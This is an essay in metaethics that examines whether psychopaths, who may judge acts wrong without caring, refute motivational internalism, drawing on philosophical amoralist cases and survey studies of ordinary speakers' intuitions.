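# Do psychopaths refute motivational internalism?

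## What does motivational internalism claim, and why would psychopaths matter to it?

In moral philosophy, motivational internalism is the view that anyone who makes a moral judgment necessarily has some motivation to act on it. Motivational externalists accept that judgment and motivation usually go together, but they think a person could judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. Philosophers mostly debated this using imaginary characters until the late 1990s, when some began to read the clinical research on psychopaths, who often seem to know that what they do is wrong and not to care.

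*Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2014) starts from an ordinary case. Two friends debate whether people in their position ought to give money to charity. One of them eventually says that they ought to, but she turns out to have no inclination to give even a trivial sum. Most people would suspect that she never really agreed. An externalist can share this suspicion, because people who think they ought to give usually feel some pull to do so, which makes her indifference fallible evidence that she doesn't think so. An internalist goes further, holding that if she feels no pull at all, she does not judge that she ought to give, whatever she says.

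For judgments of wrongness, internalism is the claim that, necessarily, if a person judges that it would be morally wrong for her to do something, she is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. In *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011) make clear that a judgment here is a state of mind, not a form of words, so someone who says "stealing is wrong" and feels nothing about it is a counterexample only if she means it. Because the connection is supposed to be necessary, a single person who sincerely judged an act wrong and was wholly unmoved would refute internalism, whereas a generalisation about how people tend to behave can have exceptions. Such a person, imagined or real, is usually called an amoralist.

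The words "at least somewhat" protect internalism from most of the everyday evidence against it. Joshua May, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012), describes someone who believes he should drive a friend to the airport but gets out of it by inventing a prior commitment. He had a motive to help, but another motive outweighed it. The same may be true of a thief or killer who thinks his crime is wrong. Some philosophers have claimed a stronger link. On J. L. Mackie's reading, Plato thought that knowledge of the Good would overrule every contrary inclination. But Connie Rosati, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), finds no contemporary philosopher who thinks that moral motivation ordinarily overrides other motives. A psychopath's criminal record, however long, therefore doesn't refute internalism by itself.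 The externalist needs a case in which someone makes a moral judgment and has no motive at all to act on it.

Internalism is also easy to confuse with moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so that ignoring them is irrational. But internalism is a claim about what moves people rather than what they have reason to do. A person might have excellent reasons to keep a promise but no desire to keep it.

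One argument that the link is necessary, which Rosati takes from the philosopher Michael Smith, is that motivation closely follows changes in moral judgment. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins the protests outside a clinic, but a friend then persuades her that it isn't wrong. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is neither depressed nor weak-willed. An internalist can easily explain this by saying that her motive came with the judgment and went with it. An externalist has to add something else, such as a standing desire to do what is right. David Brink, an externalist, suggests sympathy. If sympathy runs deep enough in human psychology, moral motivation will be widespread and predictable without being necessary.

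Psychopaths matter here because they seem to lack sympathy. If sympathy, or something like it, is what turns a moral judgment into a motive, then a person without it might still judge that an act is wrong but have no motive to avoid it. If internalists are right, no such person can exist, and anyone who has entirely lost the motive has also lost the judgment.

### The inconsistent triad

The dispute has a central place in metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and whether any of them are true, because internalism belongs to a set of claims that look plausible one at a time and seem unable to be true together. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates the set, around which he had built his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. In simplified form it runs:

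- Moral judgments are beliefs.
- Moral judgments necessarily motivate.
- Beliefs alone do not motivate.

The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, is the claim that beliefs alone do not motivate. Rosati gives the example of a patient who believes that an antibiotic will cure her infection. This belief alone does not move her to take it; she must also want to get well, or think that she ought to treat the infection. Humeans hold that beliefs and desires are separate, and that a person can have one without the other.

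If the judgment that it is wrong to break a promise is an ordinary belief, someone could hold it without any desire that would connect it to action, and she would be unmoved. But if moral judgments necessarily motivate, such a person is impossible, so at least one of these assumptions must be false.

Noncognitivists (Smith's example is A. J. Ayer) give up the claim that moral judgments are beliefs. They think a person who calls lying wrong is expressing something closer to a desire or an attitude of disapproval, which is already a motivating state. Externalists, such as Philippa Foot, give up the claim that moral judgments necessarily motivate. On their view, as Finlay (2012) describes it in *Metaethics*, a moral judgment moves only an agent who has some relevant desire. Anti-Humeans, such as John McDowell, give up the claim that beliefs alone do not motivate. They think a person who sees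 a situation as it morally is needs no extra desire to be moved by it. Smith keeps all of the claims and regards the conflict as merely apparent. He reads the link with motivation as a demand of rationality, so a person can make a moral judgment and not be moved by it, but that person is irrational.

A refutation of internalism would therefore matter well beyond moral psychology. A standard argument for noncognitivism, which Rosati gives in Russ Shafer-Landau's formulation, starts from internalism and the Humean theory and concludes that moral judgments are not beliefs. That conclusion no longer follows if internalism is false. Björnsson and colleagues report a stronger argument against noncognitivism: desire-like states always motivate, so if some moral judgments do not, moral judgments cannot be desire-like states. Moral realists, who think that moral judgments are beliefs and that some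 of them are true, would welcome either result. But neither would show that realism is correct, because moral judgments could be beliefs and all be false, as Mackie thought.

### Psychopathy and the PCL-R

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, lack of guilt and empathy, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct. The modern description goes back to Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who listed sixteen traits in 1941, including egocentricity, limited emotional reactions and a failure to learn from experience. Psychopaths are few, but Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* attributes a very large share of serious crime to them.

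The psychologist Robert Hare turned Cleckley's description into a rating scale in 1980. Its successor, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), is now the standard instrument in prisons and clinics. A trained clinician interviews the subject, reads his files, and then rates twenty items at 0 (does not apply), 1 (applies to some extent) or 2 (definitely applies), for a total between 0 and 40. The publisher, MHS, allows 90 to 120 minutes for the interview and another hour for the records (*HARE PCL-R*). The clinician needs the records to check what the subject says, since lying and manipulation are among the twenty items.

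The items fall mostly into two groups, or factors. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Psychopathy Checklist-Revised* describes factor 1 as emotional detachment, with traits such as superficial charm, manipulativeness, shallow feeling and the absence of guilt or empathy. Factor 2 is antisocial behaviour, which includes trouble from an early age, aggression, impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a low tolerance for boredom. Pérez, Herrero and colleagues explain that Hare's 2003 revision splits factor 1 into interpersonal and affective facets, and factor 2 into lifestyle and antisocial facets.

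Researchers usually count someone as a psychopath at a score of 30 or more, though some European studies use 26. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, so neither cutoff separates two kinds of people. A man who scores 29 may differ from a man who scores 31 only in how a clinician rated one item. This makes it harder to use psychopaths as a clear counterexample to internalism, because only a person with no moral motivation at all would threaten it, and someone who feels less guilt than most people may still have some moral motivation.

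The total score can also hide differences in the traits that philosophers care about. Eight items belong to factor 1, which covers emotional detachment, and ten to factor 2. Two others, promiscuity and a string of short marriages, belong to neither. Someone with the highest rating on every item outside factor 1 would have 24 points. He could then reach a cutoff of 26 with only 2 of the 16 points available on factor 1, or a cutoff of 30 with 6. Such a profile would be unusual, because the two factors tend to go together. Still, two people who both count as psychopaths can differ a good deal in how far they lack guilt and empathy. A juvenile record also adds to the total, but it has little bearing on whether a person can judge an act wrong and be unmoved.

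The PCL-R also has no item for moral judgment. Clinicians rate lack of remorse and failure to accept responsibility, but those ratings fit both internalism and its denial. A man without remorse may know that he did wrong and not care, or he may never have judged that he did wrong.

### The argument from psychopaths

The case against internalism has two premises:

(1) Psychopaths make moral judgments.

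(2) They have no motivation to match.

If both are true, some people make moral judgments and are wholly unmoved by them. Moral judgment without motivation would then be possible, so the link between the two would not be necessary and internalism would be false. The argument appeals to externalists because it concerns real people, and an actual case seems to offer a way past the disagreement over imagined amoralists. Intuitions about those imagined cases differ, as Björklund and colleagues note. Externalists find such characters easy to conceive, while many internalists think the description contains a hidden contradiction.

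Both premises are more demanding than they look. The judgments in (1) have to be sincere and the psychopath's own, and most of the evidence for them is what psychopaths say. Premise (2) concerns only the motivation that the moral judgment itself adds. A psychopath who wants to stay out of prison has a motive not to steal, but he would have the same motive if he thought theft was acceptable. The premises also have to be true of the same person at the same time. A study in which psychopaths as a group show less guilt than other prisoners does not establish (2), which might be false of every individual in the group.

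An internalist can deny (1). Psychopaths may never have properly grasped what it is for an act to be wrong, or they may use moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people count as wrong. In *Psychopathy and internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar argues that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent, and that they are therefore not counterexamples to internalism. He does think, however, that internalism has other empirical problems.

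Internalists can also deny (2) by arguing that psychopaths do have some moral motivation, but that it is so weak it rarely shows in their behaviour. Externalists will find this hard to rule out, because internalism requires only some motivation. But the reply does little to defend internalism until someone finds evidence of this motivation.

The internalist can also accept both premises and weaken the thesis. Conditional internalism is the view that moral judgment necessarily motivates people who meet some condition, such as being rational or psychologically normal, and psychopaths may well not meet it. But if even some people can make a moral judgment without being motivated, then, as Björklund and colleagues observe, the judgment may be an ordinary belief even on the Humean theory, and noncognitivists can no longer use internalism to show that it isn't.

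## What is it to use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense?

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher (not the psychologist Robert Hare), described the "inverted commas" use of moral words in 1952, long before philosophers took much interest in psychopaths. Internalists later used it to answer arguments based on an imaginary figure, the amoralist. The externalist David Brink described the best-known version in "Externalist Moral Realism" (1986) and *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). Brink's amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as apparently rational and strong-willed yet utterly indifferent, is neither deranged nor dejected.

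Depression raises a slightly different problem. Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, cites Michael Stocker's "Desiring the Bad" (1979) on accidie, a listlessness in which people may seem to stop caring about what they think they ought to do. Lenman suspects that such a person at least wants to want to do it, and so is not wholly indifferent. If she doesn't even want that, he counts her as a special and perhaps temporary kind of amoralist.

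Brink argues that we can imagine, without contradiction, an amoralist who thinks of certain demands as moral demands, rather than as what convention counts as moral, and who is still unmoved by them. *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005), a blog post in Brink's defence, describes such a man. He agrees that an act would be right, but says that he doesn't care about morality and only wants what is best for himself. According to the post, this man's character would be shocking, but he would not be incoherent.

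Brink also thinks we should take seriously the amoralist's question, "Why should I care?" The amoralist wants a non-moral reason to be moral, since asking for a moral one would be silly, and this seems a fair request. If the request is fair, recognising a moral demand is not the same as recognising a reason to comply. But a student can sincerely ask the question and still feel bad about cheating in an exam, so asking it is not a sign that a person lacks moral motivation.

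The amoralist's indifference has to be complete. Lenman notes that the thought that swearing is wrong might move a person to stop swearing, try to become someone who swears less, urge others to stop, bring up her children not to swear, or vote for a party that opposes swearing. A father who swears but tells his children off for it may be a hypocrite, but he isn't an amoralist. Lenman invites anyone who thinks they know a real amoralist to check whether that person's indifference is only partial, like the father's.

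### Hare's inverted commas

Hare's example in *The Language of Morals* (1952) is the sentence "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos." Someone could say this and mean only that people of a certain sort expect such a visit. She would be describing a standard that those people accept, not making a value judgment, and her statement would be true or false depending on what they accept. Hare thought that moral words come to be used this way when a standard has been stable for a long time. People go on applying the standard, but their judgments gradually lose evaluative force, until the standard is "ossified" and the value judgment "gets into inverted commas".

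A person who speaks this way need not be insincere. An insincere speaker says something she doesn't believe, usually to mislead, whereas the woman who says that you ought to call on the So-and-sos may fully believe that people expect it. She isn't being ironic either, because an ironic speaker wants her hearer to notice that she is mocking the standard, and this woman may have no wish to mock it. Hare also distinguished the inverted-commas use from lip service, in which a speaker does commend something, but only because everyone else does.

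She may even want to make the visit herself, because she likes the So-and-sos or is afraid of gossip. So whether she is using a word in the inverted-commas sense depends on what she means by it, not on whether she is motivated. An internalist who says that people are using moral words in this sense merely because they are unmoved has only restated internalism. The reply is stronger if we can recognise the inverted-commas use in some other way.

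Hare needed the inverted-commas sense because of his theory of moral language, prescriptivism. He held that to make a moral judgment is to tell someone to do something, so "I ought to repay the money" entails an imperative addressed to the speaker. People can be told what to do without being persuaded to do it. But in *Moral Thinking* (1981) Hare calls a statement prescriptive if anyone who agrees with it aloud, and does not act on it when the situation arises, must be agreeing insincerely. This is stricter than internalism, which requires only some motivation. A man who says he ought to repay the money, makes no move to do so, and seems to be neither lying nor joking therefore poses a problem for Hare's theory. Hare can say that the man is using "ought" in the inverted-commas sense, to report a standard honestly without prescribing anything.

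According to Brink, internalists who say the amoralist uses moral words only in an inverted-commas sense do not take him seriously enough. Lenman finds this inconclusive. Brink uses the amoralist to explain why some real people talk about right and wrong but don't seem to care, and the inverted-commas reading explains this too. Lenman also thinks that Brink begs the question if he simply insists that we can conceive of an amoralist who makes moral judgments of his own. Surveys can test whether ordinary speakers side with Brink.

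Lenman also argues that the inverted-commas use could not exist by itself. He imagines a planet called Amorality, whose universities have morality departments. Moral scientists there skilfully discover and record the moral facts, but nobody's desires or conduct change. Lenman finds this story preposterous and thinks internalists can explain why. The scientists make no moral judgments of their own, and nobody else on the planet makes any that they could report. If everybody used "good" to mean only "what other people consider good", it would mean "what other people consider to be what other people consider good", and so on without end.

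He is surely right that some people have to use moral words without inverted commas, but it doesn't follow that everybody does. People can jump queues only where others queue. In the same way, moral words might get their meaning from a community in which most people care about right and wrong, and one member who doesn't care might still learn what the words mean. Brink instead thinks a whole planet of amoralists seems absurd because human nature makes it hard for us not to care about what is in fact good. Lenman objects that this would make a single indifferent human being absurd as well. The comparison with queues avoids his objection, because it explains why one amoralist might be possible when a planet of them is not.

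### A man who shrugs

Suppose a man empties his mother's savings account. When his brother confronts him, he says "What I did was wrong" and shrugs. If he isn't lying, he may be giving his own moral judgment, or he may be using "wrong" in inverted commas. We would expect different things of him in the rest of the conversation depending on which he is doing.

| | His own judgment | Inverted commas |
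|---|---|---|
| What he means | It was wrong to take her money, whatever people think about it. | Taking her money breaks a rule that people here accept. |
| Disagreement | If he learns that people here see nothing wrong in it, he can keep his opinion and think them mistaken. | If he learns that people here see nothing wrong in it, he should take the statement back. |
| Inference | He should reject the argument "Everyone here accepts it, so it isn't wrong." | He should accept that argument. |
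| New cases | He works out an answer from what the act involves, such as who gets hurt. | He works out what other people would say, and has no answer if their rules don't cover the case. |

Asking about new cases is the weakest of these tests. Someone who knows his neighbours' rules well can extend them to a case nobody has discussed, as a lawyer extends a statute, and his answers may match those of someone judging for himself. The argument from what everyone accepts is a better test, but a modest person might still give way to his neighbours because he thinks they are probably right.

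Externalists can also use the table to reply to Lenman, who finds it mysterious what a moral belief could amount to in someone who doesn't care at all. They can say it could amount to what is in the middle column. A man who thinks his neighbours are all mistaken about theft, and argues the point, differs from a man with no opinion about theft, even if neither has any inclination to stop stealing.

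But the middle column fits both a man who cares a little that he has wronged his mother but cared more about the money, and a man who doesn't care at all. We can't tell from a shrug which man we are dealing with. Eggers (2015), in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, argues that we can't tell from ordinary conduct either, because what a person does reveals only his strongest motive. Asking him is not much better, because people may be able to say what moved them to act, but they are less likely to notice a motive that was too weak to have any effect.

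Eggers therefore imagines a choice in which nothing competes with the moral motive. A person who thinks that lying is wrong must choose between a world where people are honest and a world where they often lie. He will live in neither, and nobody will know what he chose. He feels no compassion for the people who will live there, has no general desire to do what is right, and can make the choice without effort. If internalism is true, he should choose the honest world. An externalist has to either say that he would have no preference or find some other motive that could explain a choice.

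Eggers's choice would distinguish a man who cares a little about honesty from one who doesn't care at all. But neither the amoralist nor someone who uses moral words in inverted commas would have a preference, so to tell those two apart we need the disagreements and inferences in the table. A counterexample to internalism would have to be someone who talks like a person with moral opinions of his own but has no preference at all in Eggers's choice.

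### An amoralist with his own opinions

The inverted-commas reading is hardest to believe when the amoralist's opinions match nobody else's. *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* (Bromwich, 2013) quotes such a case from Richard Joyce's *The Myth of Morality* (2001). Eugenie, a character from the Marquis de Sade, has had a careful moral upbringing when two libertines corrupt her. She still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but now she is drawn to whatever she calls wicked. She also trusts her own judgment above everyone else's, so if she thought some pleasure wicked, she would want it even if the whole world thought it permissible.

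The case works just as well without a desire to do evil for its own sake, which Bromwich doubts a human being could have. Imagine a landowner whose neighbours all approve of slavery. He works out that it is wrong, argues with them about it, and goes on buying slaves without a qualm. When he calls slavery wrong, he can hardly be reporting his neighbours' opinion, because he rejects it.

Lenman replies to such cases that an amoralist may think he understands a moral code better than the people who live by it, just as an atheist may think he understands Scripture better than believers do, and may be right. The landowner might be telling his neighbours that the principles they already accept condemn slavery if applied consistently. He would still be talking about their code, not his own.

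This answer has a limit, as Lenman admits. Someone can believe that the gods are a gang of malevolent tadpoles, but he can't expect to be understood if he offers this as a reading of St Paul. Similarly, if an amoralist's opinions are strange enough, we can no longer take them for an account of anyone's code. Lenman thinks this helps the internalist, because at that point we no longer understand what the amoralist is talking about. Suppose a man says it is wicked to step on the cracks in the pavement. If he takes long detours to avoid them, we think him odd but understand him, whereas if he walks over them without a thought, we wonder what he means by "wicked".

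Some motivation seems necessary to make sense of the man and the pavement. But an externalist can say that the motivation is evidence of what the man means, and that other evidence would work as well. The landowner provides plenty of other evidence. Suppose he rejects his neighbours' principles as well as their conclusion. He says that slavery is wrong because slaves suffer and never agreed to be slaves, and we understand him even though he does nothing about it. An internalist could reply that he must be reporting some other code, perhaps that of an imaginary society. But he has never met anyone who accepts this code, and he defends it with reasons of his own, so it is hard to see how reporting it differs from having a moral opinion. The claim that every amoralist is reporting other people's views therefore looks false, although it may be true of many actual people, including some psychopaths.

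### Smith's blind speaker

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith replies that the best we can say of amoralists is that they "try to make moral judgements but fail". This reply does not require a group whose views the amoralist reports. On this view, the landowner is trying to judge that slavery is wrong but lacks something he needs to succeed.

An externalist will object that the landowner uses the word "wrong" as competently as anyone. Smith answers by comparing him to a woman who has been blind from birth but has a reliable method of applying colour words, so she correctly says that tomatoes are red and lemons are yellow. Smith points out that many philosophers would still deny that she has mastered these words, because they think a person has the concept of red only if she can have the right visual experience in suitable conditions. If they are right, someone can apply a word correctly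 and still lack the concept, so the landowner's competence does not prove that he has the concept of wrongness.

Lenman has a similar example about taste. The inhabitants of Amorality do not eat, but their scientists study a property that happens to belong to all and only the things we find delicious. Our chefs would be excited by the results, but the scientists are not judging what is delicious, because they lack that concept.

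Neither example begs the question by itself, since neither is about morality. But they support internalism only if "wrong" is a word like "red" or "delicious". It might be more like "poisonous". A man who doesn't care about his own life or anyone else's can know which mushrooms are poisonous and mean the same thing by the word as we do. Externalists think moral words are like this, and the example of the blind woman gives them no reason to change their minds. Smith does show that they need an argument for this view. They can't just point out that the amoralist applies moral words correctly and conclude that he makes moral judgments.

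The comparison also suits amoralists who never had moral feelings better than those who lost them. A man who goes blind at forty still knows what red is. If moral concepts are like colour concepts, Eugenie may have kept hers, because she had ordinary moral feelings before she met the libertines. A psychopath who has never felt guilt is more like the woman who has never seen.

### Svavarsdóttir's cynic

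If neither side can show that the other is wrong about the amoralist, it matters which side has the burden of proof. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argues in "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" (1999) that the internalist does. Her example, which Bromwich quotes, is a moral cynic called Patrick. Virginia, who has put her own social position at risk to help a victim of political persecution, asks Patrick to help another. Helping would require almost no sacrifice from him. When she appeals to his compassion, he says he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers. She then tells him that he has a moral obligation to help. He readily agrees, but still can't be bothered, and he shows no regret later.

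Svavarsdóttir's description of Patrick makes the usual internalist explanations less attractive. He is honest to the point of cruelty and has nothing to gain by deceiving Virginia, so he is probably not being insincere. When pressed, he discusses moral questions intelligently and seems to take an independent stand on controversial ones, so he does not seem to be only repeating what others think. He usually ends such discussions by saying that he gave up trying to live by moral standards long ago.

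An internalist can say that Patrick has not made a moral judgment, or that he has some motivation to help but something outweighs it. An externalist can say that he has made the judgment and has no desire to act on it. Svavarsdóttir argues that internalists have to rule out the externalist's explanation whatever else we find out about Patrick. She thinks the burden of proof falls on them, because anyone who wants to exclude an explanation that is not obviously unreasonable should have to give a reason.

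Bromwich replies that this result depends on the choice of example. She gives Patrick a twin sister, Patricia, who hears the same moral appeal, agrees with it, and is moved to help. An internalist could accept either that Patricia's motivation came with her judgment or that it came from a separate desire to be moral, but an externalist cannot accept that her judgment was bound to motivate her. So if the burden of proof falls on whoever excludes an explanation, in this case it falls on the externalist.

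Patricia is not as good an example as Patrick, however. Both sides agree that she made a moral judgment and was moved to help. They disagree about whether she could have made the same judgment and not been moved, and nothing she does will settle this. With Patrick, they disagree about what is actually true of him, since the internalist says that he either hasn't made a moral judgment or has a motive he denies having. Svavarsdóttir is right that this calls for some evidence, but the externalist needs evidence too. Patrick says he has no inclination to help, but if Eggers is right about self-reports, he might not notice a very weak one.

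### Bromwich on understanding

Bromwich thinks the amoralist gives internalists no reason to abandon or even weaken their thesis. An imagined amoralist refutes internalism only if we find him believable and internalists cannot account for him. She grants that we can believe in someone who sorts acts into right and wrong much as we do and is unmoved. But internalists can believe in him too, because they deny that he understands the judgment that an act is wrong. Bromwich thinks a genuine moral judgment requires that understanding. Externalists assume that if he applies the word "wrong" correctly, he must understand it.

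To show that he may not, Bromwich uses an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man she calls Albert can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone. But he believes that sofas are works of art or religious objects, that most of them would collapse under considerable weight, and that many of our memories of sitting on them are delusions. If he sees someone sitting on a sofa, he may decide that a mischievous artist has made that one unusually strong. So his theory does not change which things he calls sofas. Bromwich concludes that a person can apply a word correctly without understanding the concept. She regards Smith's point about colour as an instance of this, but her own point does not require moral words to resemble colour words.

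Albert may be more useful to the externalist, though. His theory about sofas is mistaken, and he couldn't be mistaken about sofas unless he had beliefs about them. When he says that there is a sofa in the hall, his judgment seems sincere and true, even though he misunderstands what a sofa is. If moral judgments are similar, an amoralist could misunderstand wrongness and still judge that an act is wrong. If he were also wholly unmoved by that judgment, he would refute internalism.

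Bromwich considers another difference between Albert and the amoralist. Albert says very odd things about sofas, but an amoralist may say nothing odd about morality and lack only the disposition to act on what he says. Internalists then have to explain why lacking this disposition shows that he has not made a moral judgment. They can't answer that moral judgments always motivate, since this is what externalists deny. Bromwich suggests that they rely instead on other views they usually hold about moral judgment. Noncognitivists can appeal to their view that moral judgments are desire-like states, and anti-Humeans can appeal to their view that some beliefs motivate by themselves. She thinks that neither answer begs the question, because neither view follows from internalism.

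Whether an internalist can use noncognitivism against the amoralist depends on why she is a noncognitivist. If she was persuaded by the standard argument from internalism and the Humean theory of motivation, she cannot, because she would be relying on internalism to defend internalism. She would need some other reason to think that moral judgments are not beliefs, such as the difficulty of saying what moral facts could be.

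## Do ordinary speakers count an unmoved judgment as a moral judgment?

Brink and his opponents disagree about whether we can imagine someone who makes a moral judgment and is wholly unmoved by it. Several researchers have therefore asked people with no stake in the dispute.

Ordinary speakers' answers bear on internalism if internalism is a truth about the concept of moral judgment. The concept of a widow includes having had a spouse, so anyone who understands the word will refuse to apply it to a woman who never married. If motivation is part of the concept of moral judgment in the same way, people who understand the phrase "thinks it is wrong" should refuse to apply it to someone with no motivation at all.

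Philosophers' intuitions may also be biased. Björnsson and colleagues note that noncognitivists build their theories around the link between moral judgment and motivation, while realists find a necessary link hard to explain, so each side has reason to trust the intuitions that suit it. In a poll they cite, 45 of 102 metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 37 accepted or leaned towards externalism.

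### Nichols's psychopath

In an early survey, published in 2002, Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has killed people for money and has no emotional reaction to hurting others. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Asked whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, 85% of the students said yes. Nichols took this as evidence against Smith's view that moral judgments necessarily motivate rational people.

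The result did not replicate. When Björnsson and colleagues put the same story and question to 93 people online, only 48% said that John understands. Among 40 American college students, the figure was 50%.

John is also a poor test of internalism. He has no emotional reaction to hurting people, but he might still have a weak motive not to kill them, which his desire for money outweighs. And a person can "really understand" that killing is wrong in the sense of knowing that everyone else thinks it is.

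Readers might also credit John with understanding because they want to blame him. Björnsson and colleagues tested this with a story about Anna, who is trying out a new rifle sight and shoots a hiker when she could just as well have shot a cactus. In another version she shoots a parked motorcycle. If the wish to blame explained the answers, more people should have said Anna understood that her act was wrong when she shot the hiker than when she shot the motorcycle, but 58% said so for the hiker and 62% for the motorcycle. The researchers also found no correlation between how much people blamed Anna for a smaller wrong and whether they thought she understood that it was wrong, so blame is probably not the explanation.

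### Could she think so?

Strandberg and Björklund (2013), in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, explicitly ruled out weak motives. They gave 176 people, nearly all students, short stories about another Anna. In the simplest, she watches a television programme about a famine in Sudan and is not motivated at all to give money. Asked whether Anna could think she is morally required to give some, 76% said yes. If motivation were part of the concept of a moral judgment, most of them should have found this odd, as they would the idea of a widow who had never married.

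They then varied Anna's state of mind. When the story described her as mentally healthy, 79% said she could think she was required to give, and the figure was the same when she was deeply depressed. It fell to 60% when she was apathetic, and to 42% when she was a psychopath, incapable of empathy and without remorse.

People gave the same answer about Anna whether she was healthy or depression explained her indifference. This is a problem for conditional internalism, at least where the condition is psychological normality. If that condition were part of the concept of moral judgment, people should have denied that the healthy Anna made a moral judgment and accepted that the depressed Anna did.

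Strandberg and Björklund also asked 101 students about an imagined society close to Lenman's planet of Amorality. People in this society classify acts as morally required much as we do, but they are never motivated to do them. Unlike Lenman, 81% of the students said that these people could actually think they were required to do these things. The inverted-commas reading can't easily explain this answer, since nobody in the society has ordinary moral opinions for the others to report, though the students may not have considered that.

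Participants were readier to deny moral judgment to the psychopath than to the healthy Anna, though anyone who thought motivation necessary should have denied it to both. Strandberg and Björklund suggest that many of them think a psychopath can't make moral judgments at all, perhaps because she can't empathise. Most of those who denied that the psychopath makes a moral judgment had never studied philosophy. In that group, 58 said she doesn't and 31 said she does, while participants who had studied philosophy split almost evenly. Nichols's students were taking an introductory philosophy class, which might help to explain why they were so willing to credit John with moral judgment.

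If this is right, many ordinary speakers reject the externalist's real-life example, but their reason doesn't support internalism. They would deny that a psychopath makes moral judgments even if she gave to charity every week.

### Anna and the two phones

Strandberg and Björklund also worked on the study by Björnsson and colleagues, whose results look much better for internalism. In the study's story, Anna is buying a phone, and the cashier shows her two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the one on the left, $20 will go to starving children. Anna thinks that not taking the left one would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong", but she hasn't the slightest impulse to take it and tells the cashier she doesn't care which she gets. She lacks compassion and empathy, is strikingly egoistic and often behaves antisocially.

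In this case, as in the choice Eggers describes, nothing competes with the moral motive. The researchers asked separate groups whether the character understands, believes or herself thinks that it is wrong not to choose the left phone. Of those asked about "understands", 76% said yes, compared with 46% for "believes" and 49% for "herself thinks". Fewer American college students said yes, at 50% for "understands" and 34% for "believes". In a Swedish sample, 62% said yes for "understands" and 32% for the Swedish equivalent of "herself thinks".

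This gap matters because internalism is a claim about what people think, and someone can understand a moral view without holding it. Björnsson and colleagues suspect that believing something, unlike understanding it, involves endorsing it, but they found no straightforward way to test this.

They also changed the explanation of Anna's indifference. One version has no explanation, and in another a personal crisis has left her listless. To check whether people were paying attention, they added a version in which she wants the other phone for its colour, struggles with herself, takes it and later feels guilty. The table shows the answers beside those collected by Strandberg and Björklund, who asked whether Anna could think she was required to give.

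| Anna's state | Yes, she could think so | Yes, she believes it | Yes, she understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmoved, no explanation | 76% | 36% | 55% |
| Unmoved, mentally healthy | 79% | not asked | not asked |
| Unmoved, apathetic or listless | 60% | 70% | 81% |
| Unmoved, deeply depressed | 79% | not asked | not asked |
| Unmoved, psychopathic | 42% | 46% | 76% |
| Moved, but not enough | not asked | 80% | 85% |

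The studies differ most when nothing explains Anna's indifference. Björnsson and colleagues object that "could" is ambiguous, because "it could be the case" may mean only that nothing we know rules it out. Someone might then answer no because they think it very unlikely, though not impossible, that Anna felt obliged to give. But this casts doubt on the "no" answers, and most people said yes. If motivation were part of their concept of moral judgment, Anna's total lack of it would rule out the judgment whichever way they read "could".

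Denying that Anna believes something, on the other hand, is a much weaker claim than internalism. People may think she doesn't believe it without thinking she couldn't believe it while unmoved. Externalists can also infer from someone's indifference that she probably hasn't made a moral judgment.

Björnsson and colleagues tried to block this inference by stressing that Anna classifies acts just as the rest of us do. They could hardly say outright that she judges the act wrong, since that would have answered their own question. But they wrote that she "classifies" an act as "morally wrong", with the quotation marks printed in the story, which makes it easy for readers to take her words in Hare's inverted-commas sense.

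They found that people were more willing to attribute a belief to Anna when something explained her indifference, especially listlessness. They suggest that we assume by default that moral judgments come with motivation, and make exceptions when something has blocked it. They note that this fits some kinds of conditional internalism, but it fits externalism equally well. If Anna's indifference is evidence that she doesn't think the act wrong, that evidence weakens once we learn that she has stopped caring about everything. Similarly, we stop taking a friend's silence for anger when we hear that she has lost her voice. The difference between the psychopath and the unexplained case, 46% against 36%, was in any case not statistically significant.

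### Whose judgment is it?

Almost half the participants credited the psychopathic Anna with a belief. An internalist can say these participants meant only that she knows what other people call wrong. To test this, Björnsson and colleagues wrote a version in which Anna calls murder and theft "morally wrong" only because she thinks most people in her society do. She is as indifferent at the phone counter as before.

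This time 51% said that she understands it is wrong not to choose the left phone, 45% that she believes it and 20% that she herself thinks so. Björnsson and colleagues emphasize the 45%, which is practically the same as the figure for the psychopath. People are evidently willing to say that someone "believes" an act is wrong when she is only going by what others say. So when they say that the psychopath believes an act is wrong, they may not mean that she has made a moral judgment of her own.

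The answers about what Anna "herself thinks" are harder for internalists to explain. People clearly took these words to ask for her own opinion, because 49% said yes about the psychopath but only 20% did about the woman who follows other people's usage. If everyone who said yes about the psychopath had thought she was also following other people's usage, the two figures should have been about equal. Roughly three people in ten seem willing to accept that the psychopath's judgment is her own, even though it doesn't motivate her at all. That is a minority, but a large one if every competent speaker should recognise that internalism is true.

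### Believing it, and thinking it "on some level"

*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* explains the disagreement by distinguishing two ordinary senses of "belief". A thin belief requires only taking something to be true and storing it as information. A thick belief also involves feeling or action, such as emotionally endorsing a claim or promoting what it calls for. On this account, internalists are right about thick moral beliefs and externalists are right about thin ones, so their dispute is merely verbal.

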